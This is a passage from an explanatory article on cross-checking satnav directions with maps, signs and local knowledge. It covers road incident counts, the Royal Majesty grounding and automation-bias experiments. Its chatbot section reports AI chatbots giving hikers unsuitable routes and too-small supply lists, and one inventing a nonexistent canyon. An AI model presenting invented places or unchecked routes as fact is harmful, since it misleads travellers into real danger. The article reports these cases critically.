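| Ferry line treated as a road | 3 | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Other bridge limit | 2 | No | No | Yes | Yes |

On this reading, a road atlas would clearly have exposed the error in 13 of the 120 incidents. It might have helped in another 60, depending on the atlas and the size of the error, and would not have helped in the other 47. Local knowledge does best in almost every row, but many of the drivers did not know the area.

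### Wrong towns, ferries and borders

An atlas is best at catching large errors. The AA, a British motoring organisation, advises drivers to check before they leave that the satnav is taking them to the right Farnborough, since there are Farnboroughs in Hampshire, Warwickshire and Kent. An atlas index lists them one under another, and the maps show how far apart they are. The trip to the wrong La Plagne, also in Lin and colleagues' collection, was the same kind of error. A topographic map is less useful here because one sheet covers a small area and is unlikely to include both places.

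If the satnav has the right name but the wrong coordinates, whether a paper map reveals the error depends on its size. An atlas shows at once that a destination is in the next county. A delivery point 300 metres out is only 1.5 millimetres off on the page, so the driver has to look for a street name or house number instead.

Ferries and borders are also easy to check on paper. Routing software may store a ferry crossing as just another stretch with a travel time, but an atlas prints it as a line across water. Ferry and border errors are the ones an atlas shows most clearly, but they account for only five incidents, a small part of this collection.

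### Rough roads and bad shortcuts

The largest group, 30 incidents, involved the physical characteristics of the road. A later paper, *Towards Better Driver Safety* (2020), adds the 17 clearance incidents to these and attributes 47 of the 158 incidents to dangerous recommended routes. That is about 30% of all the incidents, or 39% of the 120 with a recorded cause.

Some of the worst cases in the collection happened on remote roads. A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option on their device, and the route included a road that got little maintenance. They were stranded for 49 days, and the husband died. Lin and colleagues counted problems with route preferences like this one in 18 incidents. Even a basic atlas shows the distance to the next town, which the turn-by-turn view on a small screen leaves out. An atlas might also have shown the state of the road, depending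 on the publisher.

Topographic maps do better because they usually distinguish surfaced roads from tracks. Ordnance Survey maps of Britain also use different symbols for minor roads wider and narrower than 4 metres. Contour lines show steep climbs. In Herisau, Switzerland, cars and delivery trucks looking for a residential street keep getting stuck on a steep gravel road closed to vehicles, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*. A topographic map could have shown drivers the slope, and there were signs at the road.

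A printed map can't show a road's current condition. A British couple and their children spent four days stuck on an unsealed road in Australia after torrential rain turned it to mud. They had thought the route was a significant shortcut. A map could have shown them that the road was unsealed, but they would also have needed a weather report to know that it was impassable. Lin and colleagues found more strandings than expected on dirt roads, and also in severe weather.

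The tide is a similar problem. The Amazon van that got stuck off the Essex coast in February 2026 had reached the Broomway by way of Wakering Stairs, according to the coastguard, quoted in GB News' *Amazon driver stranded in sea after following GPS satnav*. A topographic map shows this path running out over tidal flats, which should be enough to stop a van driver. Anyone planning to walk it would also need a tide table.

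### Bridges, traffic rules and spoken instructions

Ordinary atlases leave out most bridge heights, weight limits and turning bans, so drivers using them have to rely on signs at the restriction or ahead of it. Atlases for truck drivers do list low bridges. Some city street maps print arrows on one-way streets, but these go out of date whenever the council changes the traffic scheme.

The 18 incidents with confusing instructions or displays are harder still to catch with a paper map, because the planned route may have been correct. One driver was approaching a freeway on-ramp beside a railway line at night when he followed his device's instruction to turn right and turned onto the tracks. Ten kilometres later a train destroyed his car, and he survived by jumping out. If the ramp and the railway were 20 metres apart, the gap would be a tenth of a millimetre in an atlas and less than a millimetre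 on a 1:25,000 map.

A crash near Milton Keynes in November 2023 shows the limits of both maps and signs. Amal Mohamed Ahmed, apparently following spoken directions, drove down an exit slip road onto the A5 and collided head-on with a car driven by Tracey Haybittle. Both women died. The assistant coroner reported in *Tracey Haybittle* (Cummings, 2024) that commonly used satnav apps displayed the right map at this junction, but that their spoken commands were likely to confuse drivers and direct them down the wrong slip road. Cummings based this finding on police enquiries and accounts from people who had made the same mistake.

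National Highways (2024), which runs England's main roads, drove the route with Google Maps, Apple Maps and Waze and found no case where they routed drivers against the No Entry signs at the slip road. Apple (2024) also investigated and found no data or routing error. A driver who had compared the planned route with a paper map at home would probably have found that they agreed, and both would have been right. The useful comparison was between the spoken instruction and the app's screen, which used the same data but not the misleading wording.

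Drivers could also compare their sat nav's directions with road signs. After the crash, National Highways put up very large temporary No Entry signs, and in May 2024 it added signs reading "Do not follow Sat Nav". Cummings reported that drivers were still turning early and trying to go the wrong way. A "Yes" in the sign column of the table therefore means only that a sign can show the necessary information. Google and Apple later agreed to change their audio prompts, according to BBC News' *Sat-nav companies make changes after fatal crash*, and TomTom said it had recently changed its own.

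Some incidents had nothing to do with wrong directions. Distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal ones, and looking at a paper map while driving would be no safer than looking at a screen. One driver killed a cyclist while using the zoom function on a navigation device that may have been showing the right place.

Position errors did not appear as a cause in the collection. Lin and colleagues suspect, however, that navigation systems misled three drivers on railway tracks by moving the dot onto the nearest road. These drivers could not have learned much from a map, and the rails were hard to see in the dark. The absence of position errors is also weak evidence about ships and aircraft, or about places where spoofing is now common.

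### What paper maps get wrong

Paper maps also have errors, most often because they are old. The AA tells drivers to update their satnavs regularly so that they include new roads and traffic systems. Drivers have to replace an atlas to update it, and even a new one is out of date by the time it has been edited and printed.

An old paper map is more reliable for checking places than for checking roads. Towns, coasts and hills don't move, so a twenty-year-old atlas will still show that the village of Wales is in Yorkshire, far from Cardiff. But it may lack a bypass that opened ten years ago, and a driver who trusts the atlas over the satnav will then mistake a correct instruction for an error.

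Other inaccuracies are deliberate. A line half a millimetre wide on a 1:200,000 map represents 100 metres on the ground, which is much wider than most roads. The mapmaker has to exaggerate a road's width to make it visible, and may shift the railway next to it so that both can be seen. Atlases also leave out many lanes to avoid clutter. If the satnav directs the driver down a lane that isn't in the atlas, that says little about whether the route is wrong, but a missing motorway would be a good reason to stop and check.

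A map check before departure also covers only the route the satnav first proposed, so it misses any change made during the journey. In research by the road safety charity IAM RoadSmart, 42% of drivers said their satnav had changed the route mid-journey and taken them off the main network onto country lanes, according to Road Safety GB's *Congestion and sat-navs diverting drivers onto higher-risk roads* (2026). Such a change is not necessarily an error, but rural roads carried 45% of Britain's traffic in 2024 and had 60% of its road deaths, as Lancefield reported in *Drivers told to consider ignoring sat nav directions*.

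### How often drivers report bad directions

News reports leave out the ordinary wrong turns that end in a three-point turn and some swearing. A 2026 survey of 1,601 UK drivers by the RAC, a British motoring and breakdown company, gives some idea of how widespread these are. According to TaxiPoint's *LOCAL KNOWLEDGE WINS* (2026), 91% of the drivers used a satnav, although most of those did so only occasionally and most users sometimes ignored its directions. The main complaints were:

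| What drivers reported | Share | Source most likely to reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Satnav did not always identify traffic jams ahead | 52% | Live traffic reports |
| Sent along small or narrow roads | 44% | Topographic map or local knowledge |
| Sent down a dead end that was hard to reverse out of | 19% | Street map or sign |
| Sent the wrong way along a one-way street | 11% | Sign |

The last column is again a judgement, not part of the survey. Bodyshop Magazine's *Sat-navs raise risk of head-on collision for 10% of drivers* gives the same percentages. Neither article states the period covered, so the figures don't give an error rate per journey. Someone who met one dead end in fifteen years of driving may count the same as someone who met one last week.

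Drivers may also blame the satnav's route when the fault was in its instructions. After the A5 crash, people reported that their apps had directed them down the exit slip road, but test drives found no such route. Some of the 11% may similarly have had a correct route but an instruction that came too early or could apply to two turnings. Updating the map would not fix that kind of satnav failure.

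Navigation systems also cause trouble that no driver would report as a bad direction. In a later study of news reports, the group of Johannes Schöning, one of Lin's co-authors, identified 90 incidents between 2010 and 2023 in which navigation systems caused problems on the roads. According to the Swiss National Science Foundation, which funded the work, half of the traffic disruptions were jams and a third came from heavy vehicles passing through, often on roads that were not built for them. An atlas can show a truck driver that a shortcut runs through a village, but not how many other drivers have received the same suggestion.

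### Directions from chatbots

A chatbot can describe a place that doesn't exist, which is an unusual mistake for a satnav. A satnav builds its route from stretches of road in its stored data, so even a terrible route usually follows real roads. A chatbot generates text, and it may write a fluent description without first looking up the places in a mapping service. Digital Trends gives the example of the "Sacred Canyon of Humantay" in Peru, which the OECD's tracker of AI incidents lists as a chatbot's invention.

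A paper map is a good test of such an answer if it is detailed enough. Humantay is a real mountain with a well-known lake, so a traveller who looked for the name would find part of it. The contour lines on a topographic map would show whether there was a canyon nearby, but a map of all of Peru could omit a real canyon.

In other cases, the places were real but the route was unsuitable. Two Lithuanian hikers in Poland's Tatra Mountains asked ChatGPT for a faster way to the Five Lakes Valley, according to the same article. They followed its answer up towards the peak of Niebieska Turnia and onto a traverse called Świnicka Ławka, which requires climbing experience that neither had. On 4 July 2026, unable to go forward or back, they contacted the volunteer rescue service, and a helicopter brought them down.

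A hiking map would have shown them whether a marked trail went that way, and its closely packed contours would have shown that the ground was steep. It might not have shown how difficult the traverse was, because contour lines at 10-metre intervals can miss a five-metre step in the rock. They needed a guidebook or someone who knew the route to find that out. The year before, a couple in British Columbia also needed rescuing after following an AI-planned route on Unnecessary Mountain. They lacked the right equipment and did not know enough about the forecast, and a map would not have helped with either problem.

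Three novice hikers used Google's chatbot Gemini to plan a climb of Mount Shasta, in northern California, at the end of August 2026. Jefferson Public Radio's *Mount Shasta hikers relied on AI. Their trip ended in a rescue* reports that they reached the summit at about 7 p.m., although rangers recommend turning back at noon. They started down as it got dark, one of them injured a knee in a fall, and they spent the night in Mud Creek Canyon. Rangers and volunteers found them the next morning, "exhausted, hungry and thirsty".

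The men told a sheriff's deputy that they had relied heavily on Gemini for their route and packing list. The sheriff's office said the chatbot's recommended amounts of food and water were far less than they needed. A topographic map might have helped them stay on course on the way down. It would not have corrected the packing list or shown them when to turn round, but they could have got help with both by calling the ranger station.

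Nick Meyers, the lead climbing ranger, put only part of the blame on the chatbot. "It wasn't terrible information," he said, adding that the men had poor mountain sense and made some bad decisions. They had also overestimated their fitness, according to *AI gets people into trouble in the backcountry* (Peterson, 2026).

The same rangers met a man wandering around at a trailhead with a printed map that an AI system had produced. It showed prominent features on the wrong side of a nearby mountain. The map needed no battery or signal, but it was no more reliable than the system that had drawn it. If he had used it to check the chatbot's directions, the two could have agreed because of a common-cause error. The mountain itself was a better source, because he could have lined up the map with a compass and seen which side the features were on.

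Using several apps doesn't guarantee safety either. A helicopter crew in British Columbia rescued a 16-year-old from a ledge on Crown Mountain after he planned his trip with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The news stories focused on the chatbot, but Peterson reports that the teenager later said he had also consulted Google Maps and the hiking app AllTrails. Without knowing what each of them showed him, it is impossible to tell which one led him to the ledge, if any did.

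Experts quoted in Peterson's article, as republished by Mother Jones (2026), recommend checking plans against guidebooks and current maps from the agencies that manage the land or, better still, with a ranger or guide. One of them, Chris Flathmann, is a computing professor who studies AI and search and rescue. He and others warn that a chatbot's confident answer may come from Reddit threads and old YouTube videos. If a guidebook repeats the same outdated trail description, comparing the two would not reveal the error.

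More people are now planning trips this way. The superintendent of Grand Teton National Park in Wyoming told Peterson that the share of visitors who reported using AI for travel information rose from zero to 26% in about a year. Search and rescue calls in Wyoming have not clearly risen so far. The state had 312 in 2026 by late October, when her article appeared, compared with 466 in all of 2025 and 377 in 2024. At that pace, 2026 would end with about 385, well below 2025 and close to 2024.

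These totals cover calls of every kind, so a small increase in rescues of people who had followed a chatbot might not show in them. Meyers said it was not yet clear whether there would be one. His office averages a dozen rescues a year and expected about the usual number in 2026. By early September, he had seen three incidents involving AI, and only the climbers in Mud Creek Canyon had needed a rescue.

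## Why do people who have a second source fail to compare it?

The cruise ship Royal Majesty had a GPS receiver and a Loran-C receiver, both mounted above the chart table. When the ship ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995, the GPS position was about 17 nautical miles off and the Loran-C position was correct. For more than a day, the officers had gone to that table every hour and copied down the GPS position. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), which draws on testimony and instrument records, shows that the Loran-C was one of several sources that could have exposed the error.

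### From Bermuda to the shoal

The ship left St George's, Bermuda, shortly after noon on 9 June with 1,509 people on board, bound for Boston, 677 miles away. At about 12:30 p.m., as the harbour pilot got off, the navigator compared the GPS with the Loran-C. The two positions agreed to within about a mile, which was normal so far from the Loran transmitters. He did the cross-check properly, but about 20 minutes too early to catch the GPS failure.

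The GPS receiver began to lose its satellite signals at 12:52 p.m., which the NTSB counted as 52 minutes into the voyage. Its antenna cable lay unsecured on the roof of the bridge, where crew members occasionally walked, and the connection at the antenna had separated. The signals returned briefly at 1:09 p.m. and stopped for good about three minutes later. These times come from the bell log, an automatic recorder that took its course and speed from the GPS. They are more precise than the half hour that Johnson and colleagues gave. After the final signal loss, the log alternated between courses of 197° and 000° while the ship steered about 336°.

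The receiver chirped for one second, like a wristwatch, and switched to dead reckoning. For the rest of the voyage it displayed the letters SOL and DR, for no satellite solution and dead reckoning, but they were small, and the receiver was in the chart room, behind the console where the officer on watch normally sat. The installer had not connected it to a louder alarm. The receiver also marked the position data it sent to the autopilot as invalid, but the autopilot came from another manufacturer, whose engineers had not programmed it to read that mark.

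An east-northeasterly wind of about 16 knots pushed the *Royal Majesty* west-southwest, and nothing corrected for it. Degani, in *The Grounding of the Royal Majesty*, puts the drift at about half a mile an hour. After the first night the ship was several miles off its track, but it was in the open ocean, with no land or buoys in sight to reveal the error.

The navigator, on watch again from noon on 10 June, plotted his hourly positions from the GPS, though he testified that he frequently looked at the Loran-C as well. The chief officer, who relieved him at 4 p.m., said he had compared the two at 5 and 6 p.m. and found the Loran-C position about a mile southeast of the GPS position. That is hard to believe, because by Degani's estimate the ship was already 14 miles off its route at 5 p.m., and a working Loran-C receiver would have shown it far to the west-southwest. The NTSB found no evidence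 that the Loran-C had malfunctioned, and concluded that the officers were not deliberately cross-checking.

At 4:45 p.m. the captain telephoned the bridge to ask when the chief officer expected to see the BA buoy, which marked the southern entrance to the Boston shipping lanes. The chief officer said it was about two and a half hours away. At 6:45 p.m. a target appeared on the radar about 7 miles off, at the time, bearing and distance the chief officer expected. It also lay where the electronic map on the radar screen showed the BA buoy. When the ship passed the target at 7:20 p.m., 1.5 miles away, the glare of the setting sun kept him from seeing what it was.

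The radar echo was probably from the AR buoy, which marked a wreck 15 miles west-southwest of the BA buoy. The ship had drifted about the same distance in the same direction, so the echo appeared on the screen at the symbol for the BA buoy. If the ship had been 10 miles off its track, there would have been no echo there.

The master rang again at 7:30 p.m. The chief officer told him that they had passed the buoy ten minutes earlier and that he had detected it on radar. The master did not ask whether he had seen it by eye. The chief officer had not, but he did not mention this to the master or to the second officer, who took over at 8 p.m.

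The second officer reduced the radar range from 12 miles to 6. At about 8:30 p.m. a lookout reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported several high red lights on the same side. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing about them. The red lights were on radio towers on Nantucket, about 30 miles from the shipping lanes, and ships in the lanes could not normally see them.

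At 8:42 p.m. a fishing boat radioed a cruise ship, addressing it by its true position, 41°02′N, 69°24′W. The fishing crew thought the ship was in the wrong place, but they said so only to another boat, in Portuguese. The NTSB could not establish whether the ship's second officer was listening, but thought it reasonable that he did not reply, because the position was about 17 miles from where he believed he was. An officer who trusted the navigation display would have thought the call was for another ship.

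The master came to the bridge, looked at the chart and the radar map, and left without hearing about the lights. At 9:45 p.m. he telephoned to ask whether the second officer had seen the next buoy, BB. The second officer said he had, although he had not seen it by eye or on radar, and repeated this when the master returned at 10 p.m. The second officer later testified that he had "checked the GPS and was on track" and that "perhaps the radar did not reflect the buoy".

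The master left at 10:10 p.m. A few minutes later a lookout reported blue and white water dead ahead, a sign of shallows, and the ship sailed through it. At 10:20 p.m. the ship suddenly veered to port and then to starboard. The master ran up from his office, switched on the second radar at the 12-mile range and saw Nantucket less than 10 miles away. He ordered hard right rudder, but the ship grounded on Rose and Crown Shoal before the helmsman could respond. He had somebody check the GPS against the Loran-C only after the grounding. Nobody was hurt, but repairs and lost revenue cost about $7 million.

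The echo sounder could also have given a warning. Its alarm normally went off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel, but somebody had set it to zero, as the crew did in harbour to keep it quiet, and had not changed it back. The NTSB estimated that with the usual setting, or with the depth shown on the console, the second officer might have known something was wrong 40 minutes before the grounding.

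### The master's checks

The master visited or telephoned the bridge two to four times each watch, made his officers plot the position every hour, and asked about each buoy by name. During his visits he compared the plotted positions with the radar map and found that they agreed.

The two sources agreed because both relied on the failed GPS. The computer used the GPS position to place the radar map, a drawing of the planned track and buoys, on the screen. The screen also showed real radar echoes, which did not depend on satellites, but out at sea the radar had little to detect except a buoy that happened to match the drawing.

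The autopilot calculated its own dead-reckoning position and sounded a loud alarm if this differed from the GPS position by more than 200 metres. Once the GPS receiver had also switched to dead reckoning, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so the two positions continued to match as the ship drifted. The officers had come to rely on this alarm, and the NTSB thought they probably didn't know about this limitation.

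Asking about the buoys was a better check, because a buoy's position doesn't depend on the GPS. A firm "no" from either officer would probably have saved the ship. But the chief officer had identified the first buoy partly from the GPS position, and the second officer reported the second one because the GPS showed him on track. The master thought his officers were telling him what they had seen, but much of each answer came from the GPS.

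Company rules required officers to check the position at least every 30 minutes, but did not specify how or require them to compare the GPS with the Loran-C. The rules did require an officer to call the master if a navigation mark failed to appear on time, but the second officer broke that rule.

### Four explanations

People may fail to compare a second source because they don't look at it, look without taking it in, read an ambiguous sign as confirmation, or judge that the check isn't worth the effort. The Royal Majesty's officers missed signs for more than one reason. The right-hand column below is an interpretation of the testimony.

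| Sign of trouble | What happened | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Loran-C position | The second officer did not use it; the others said they had looked | Not looking, perhaps because the check seemed unnecessary |
| Depth of water | Alarm at zero, depth not on the console display | Not looking |
| SOL and DR on the GPS display | The officers copied the coordinates from the same small screen | Looking without taking in |
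| First buoy | The chief officer saw a radar echo where he expected one | Ambiguous sign read as confirmation |
| Second buoy | The second officer blamed the radar for its absence | Contrary sign explained away |
| Red lights, discoloured water | The second officer acknowledged the reports | Unclear |

The last row shows that an accident report can leave it unclear why someone failed to compare the two sources. An officer who says "thank you" to a lookout may have barely heard him, or may have thought about the lights and decided they were fishing boats. Researchers can separate these possibilities better in experiments, where they know what was on the screen and sometimes what people looked at.

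### Not looking

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), the psychologists Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simplified flight task in which they had to follow a target and respond when gauges showed certain readings. Some students also had a computer aid that announced these events and recommended what to do. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, while the gauges were always accurate and everyone could check them.

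When the aid failed to announce an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, while those who used only the gauges responded correctly to the same events 97% of the time. Since people did well without the aid, hard-to-read gauges can't explain the misses. These misses are omission errors, like the officers' failure to notice the change to dead reckoning when no loud alarm sounded.

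*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, describes another experiment on attention. Volunteers did several flight tasks at once while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They were poor at noticing the system's failures when its reliability had stayed constant, but they did well when watching it was their only job. They were evidently able to monitor the system, but gave their attention to the other tasks when they had them.

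The crew of the Royal Majesty had also learned to wait for certain warnings of GPS trouble. Earlier trouble, which they called "chopping", made the radar map jump about and usually set off the autopilot's loud alarm. On the voyage that ended in the grounding, the map moved smoothly and the alarm was silent. The NTSB says the officers should have checked the receiver's status themselves and used the alarm as a backup, but they relied on the alarm alone. The agency saw the same pattern in a 1987 Northwest Airlines crash in Michigan, where the crew apparently relied on a system that should have warned them if the flaps and slats were wrongly set for take-off.

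The autopilot's manufacturer had warned in the manual that if everything worked perfectly, "the navigator loses interest in overseeing a faultlessly functioning system".

Drivers report something similar, although they also report benefits. Forbes (2009), in *Behavioural adaptation to in-vehicle navigation systems*, surveyed 450 drivers. Satnav users believed that they misread signs when leaving a roundabout less often than other drivers did, but that they more often drove without fully attending to the road. These impressions may be unreliable, since 24 drivers in one of Forbes's simulator studies were poor judges of how much entering a destination had affected their driving. In his second survey, of 872 satnav users, some said they had followed directions that were inaccurate, illegal or potentially dangerous.

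### Looking without taking in

People can also fail to notice information in front of them when their attention is on something else, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. *Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Driving Task* (Kennedy, 2012) tested this with a road sign. Participants drove through a simulated town following spoken directions, the last of which was to turn left at a junction clearly marked with a "no left turn" sign. Of the 76 participants, 59 (77.6%) failed to detect the sign.

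Kennedy tried to vary how demanding the drive was by changing the density of the traffic, but this did not work. Her summary mentions no group that drove without spoken directions, so it is impossible to say how many of the 59 missed the sign because of the guidance. Some drivers would miss a sign in an unfamiliar simulator anyway, and the share might be 10% or 60%. An instruction in a laboratory may also carry the experimenter's authority, which a dashboard satnav lacks.

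*Impact of Device Reliability and Route Exposure on Navigational Performance*, by Kennedy, Bliss and Nunes, summarises a 2013 paper by Kennedy and Bliss that has the same title as the thesis and may report the same drivers. The navigation aid gave five correct directions before the illegal one, and 79.5% of participants made the turn. Of those, 72.7% said they turned because the device told them to. Drivers could give that answer whether they missed the sign or saw it and trusted the device instead.

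Repeated warnings can also fail outside the laboratory. Kennedy and colleagues recount that Apple Maps once gave drivers a route to a terminal at Fairbanks International Airport, in Alaska, that crossed the main runway. The route passed several signs and a gate, but so many drivers carried on that the airport had to barricade the access road. Some of them probably saw the gate and still followed the route.

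Listening to directions may use up some of the attention a driver needs to check them. In an experiment by Lancaster University and Royal Holloway, University of London, people following complicated satnav-style instructions drove faster, steered less steadily and were less likely to notice pedestrians who might step out, the NZ Herald reported. A single simple instruction had no significant effect on their driving. If complicated instructions also make drivers less likely to notice signs, they are most likely to miss one at a complicated junction, where the satnav gives the most instructions and a wrong turn is easiest to make.

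*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) provides the strongest evidence that looking at a second source is not enough. Participants supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system with the help of an aid that diagnosed faults. They could test each diagnosis against the system's own readings, which they had to open on the screen, so the researchers could record which ones they had opened. After a run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

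Some of the participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had not opened all the readings they needed. Others had opened all of them, so a log would have shown a complete check, but they followed the aid even though the values contradicted it. The researchers concluded that some of these people had actively discounted the contradictory readings and that others had looked at them without processing what they meant.

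The hourly plots on the Royal Majesty were a similar case. For each plot, an officer copied the latitude and longitude from a screen about 3 inches high that also displayed SOL and DR. All the watch officers knew what these letters meant, but each testified that he had not seen them before the grounding. The officers may have learned to ignore the letters, which had appeared and disappeared during every spell of chopping. The letters were also much smaller than the coordinates, which were the only information the officer needed for the plot. The NTSB wanted a more conspicuous display, among other changes.

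### Reading ambiguous signs as confirmation

The chief officer saw a real buoy on the radar, but he mistakenly treated the echo as proof that the GPS was right. He could not tell from the echo alone which buoy he had found. The light could have helped him identify it, because the BA buoy flashed four times every 20 seconds and the AR buoy flashed every 2.5 seconds. In the glare he might not have been able to count the flashes, but he could still have recorded the buoy as unidentified and compared the GPS with the Loran-C.

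He later explained that the GPS and radar displays had made visual confirmation seem unnecessary. His reasoning was circular, because he was using the GPS to identify the buoy and the buoy to confirm the GPS.

The second officer dealt with each contrary sign separately. A radar can miss a buoy, and a red light at night can belong to almost anything. Taken one at a time, these explanations were not absurd. A calculation with invented figures shows why they should have worried him together. Suppose he began the watch believing that there was only one chance in a thousand that the ship was far off its track. Suppose too that on a clear night, he would miss the BB buoy both by eye and on radar one time in 20 if the ship was on track, and always if it was not. The missing buoy then multiplies the odds of being off track by 20:

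1 to 999 × 20 = 20 to 999, or about one chance in 51

If high red lights appear on that side one night in 50 when the ship is on track, and always when it is near Nantucket, the odds rise by another factor of 50:

20 to 999 × 50 = 1,000 to 999, or about an even chance

This assumes that the two signs are related only through the ship's position. Even with less generous figures, an officer who trusted the GPS completely at 8 p.m. had good reason to check the chart by 10 p.m., before anyone reported white water. His estimate stayed at one in a thousand because he explained each sign away and then forgot it.

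Professional pilots can even remember confirmation that they never saw. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator for *Automation Bias* (1998). During one flight, an automated message reported an engine fire, but the other engine indications were normal. Every pilot who received this false alert shut the engine down, and many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that the simulator had not shown.

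The pilots made a commission error by shutting down an engine, but they had a reason to hurry, since a real fire could get worse while they checked. A message that the ship is on track gives no such reason to hurry. The students in the 1999 experiment also made commission errors, without any risk of fire. They followed the aid's recommendation about two thirds of the time when the gauges contradicted it.

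False memories matter for accident reports because the reports depend heavily on what people say they saw. The chief officer reported a one-mile difference between the Loran-C and the GPS, which was about what he would have expected on a normal voyage. He may have invented it to protect himself, or he may have sincerely remembered taking a routine reading that he never took.

### When the check seems not worth its cost

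According to the NTSB, the officers may also have considered a second position source unnecessary because the GPS had worked so well for more than three years. The second officer said he regarded the Loran-C as a backup and did not use it to verify the GPS.

Failing to compare the two sources can be reasonable. Moray and Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that we can call an operator complacent only after working out how often an ideal operator would have looked. Anyone who divides their attention between several things will miss some failures between glances, and the more reliable a system is, the less attention it deserves. The students in the experiments who neglected their gauges missed more events, but that alone does not prove they divided their attention badly.

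A check is worth making when

chance that the system is wrong × chance that the check reveals it × loss avoided > cost of the check

If a satnav is wrong once in a thousand trips on a familiar road, and each mistake adds ten minutes, a perfect check would save the driver an average of 0.6 seconds per trip, so stopping to unfold a map would waste time. On a remote desert track in summer, the same chance of error could justify half an hour with a map and a call to a ranger. Many drivers seem to make this kind of judgement, since most satnav users in the RAC survey said they sometimes ignored their satnav's directions.

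The argument is much weaker for the Royal Majesty. Degani describes the GPS and Loran-C units as within arm's reach of the chart table, so an officer already plotting the hourly position only had to read a second position and mark it on the chart. If each check took a minute and cost $10, including the distraction, the grounding, at about $7 million, cost as much as 700,000 checks. Hourly checks would have paid for themselves if they prevented one such accident in 80 years of continuous sailing, even without counting the risk to 1,509 lives. The crew had been seeing temporary GPS failures for months.

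Checking from the main console took more effort, because the officer had to leave his seat and stop watching the view ahead. That may be why the second officer did not get up to investigate the lights. It doesn't explain why he didn't compare the sources during the hourly plots, when he was already at the chart table.

Checking less often would still have been enough. The error grew by about half a mile an hour, and the watch changed eight times between the failure and the grounding. Comparing the two positions at each change would have shown a gap of roughly 7 miles by 4 a.m. on the second day, well above the normal difference of no more than a mile or so. A single comparison before entering the shipping lanes would have revealed an error of about 15 miles. An officer could reasonably have ignored the Loran-C for most of the voyage, as long as he checked it near land or when something he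 expected to see did not appear.

A low failure rate also applies to ordinary conditions, which the second officer no longer had in his last two hours. Once a buoy is missing and strange lights appear, he should consider how likely the GPS is to be wrong given those signs. An officer can be rational to check a reliable system only rarely and still be wrong to carry on without checking it when such signs appear.

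People can misjudge whether the risk of an error justifies the effort of checking, because they rarely find out about errors that did no harm. If a ship in mid-ocean is 5 miles off its track for an hour and the GPS then recovers, an officer who never compares it with another source will count that hour as evidence that the GPS is reliable. The crew's confidence in the GPS rested partly on the failures they had noticed, all of which had been obvious because the radar map jumped.

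### A learned route and an unreliable guide

To test the paper map directly, researchers would give drivers a map and a navigation aid that sometimes goes wrong, then record whether they consult the map and notice the error. The experiment by Kennedy and colleagues comes close, but its drivers had memorized the route instead of carrying a map. Forty-one students played ambulance drivers who had to collect three patients and return to the hospital. Beforehand, they spent six minutes studying the route on a map and another six studying pictures or videos of its turns and stops. The researchers then tested them on the route and corrected their mistakes.

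Each student drove the route twice with a spoken navigation aid. They were told before one drive that the aid was 75% reliable and before the other that it was 95% reliable. The fourth direction differed from the route they had learned but would still have led to their destinations. The stated reliability made no significant difference to how they drove.

The students did better with experience. In the first drive, 15 of the 41 students ran out of time, compared with 6 in the second, and the average time they spent stopped fell from 94 seconds to 45. Kennedy and colleagues believe that the students recognised the wrong directions in the first drive but hesitated to overrule the aid, and that in the second they ignored it sooner and relied on what they had learned.

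This is plausible, but the students were driving the same streets in the same simulator for the second time, so they would probably have been quicker even with a perfect aid. If they had gone back to the route they had learned, which was the shortest, they should also have driven a shorter distance. The average distance fell by about 7%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers measured speed, time, distance and completed stops, but not when a student noticed that the voice and the remembered map disagreed, so the results don't show whether students who followed a wrong direction had noticed the disagreement.

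## Does following directions weaken the knowledge needed to check them?

Drivers on familiar roads, like the students in the ambulance experiment, can check a satnav against their mental map, which is their memory of where places are and how the roads connect them. A direction that conflicts with this map may seem wrong. Experiments give fair evidence that people learn less about a route when a device guides them than when they use a paper map. The evidence that years of satnav use reduce the ability to navigate is much weaker.

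### The map in a driver's head

Müller-Plath (2019), in *How Does Digital Navigation on Sailboats Affect Spatial Abilities at Sea?*, lists three kinds of knowledge in a mental map, and each can expose different mistakes. A driver with landmark knowledge may notice that a familiar supermarket should have appeared by now. Route knowledge, the sequence of turns between two places, is enough to spot a departure from the usual way to work but not to judge an unfamiliar detour. Judging the detour requires overview knowledge, a sense of where places lie relative to one another. A driver who knows that the harbour is to the west has reason to question a route there that keeps heading east.

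A driver can consult a mental map without stopping or looking away from the road. Whether it provides an independent check on the satnav depends on how the driver learned the area. A person who has only ever followed the satnav to a friend's house remembers the satnav's route, and that memory will match the satnav's directions even if the route is bad.

A paper map can't fully replace this knowledge. Porathe (2008) points out in *Measuring effective map design for route guidance* that even a good map is not enough for safe navigation unless the navigator knows where they are on it. Suppose a driver has followed thirty spoken turns through an unfamiliar region and opens an atlas because the road looks wrong. If she remembers passing a large reservoir and then driving north for half an hour, she has only a small area to search. Without any memory of the route, she will have to find a signpost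 before she can locate herself on the map.

### Paper maps against digital guidance

*Don't ditch your paper maps just yet* (Jarrett, 2008) describes a study in which Ishikawa and colleagues asked 66 people to walk to six places in a city. Each route was 157 to 325 yards long and had three turns. Twenty-two people used a phone with GPS, 23 used an A4 paper map, and 21 followed a researcher along each route before walking it alone. The phone users walked further and more slowly than the map users, stopped more often, and showed less knowledge of the routes when they sketched them afterwards. The people who had followed a researcher were the fastest and stopped least.

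The researchers thought unfamiliar technology was part of the reason. The small screen also could not always show the walker's position and destination together, and its constant updates encouraged people to look down at it. The first two problems have eased since 2008, so these results may exaggerate the difference between a paper map and a modern phone.

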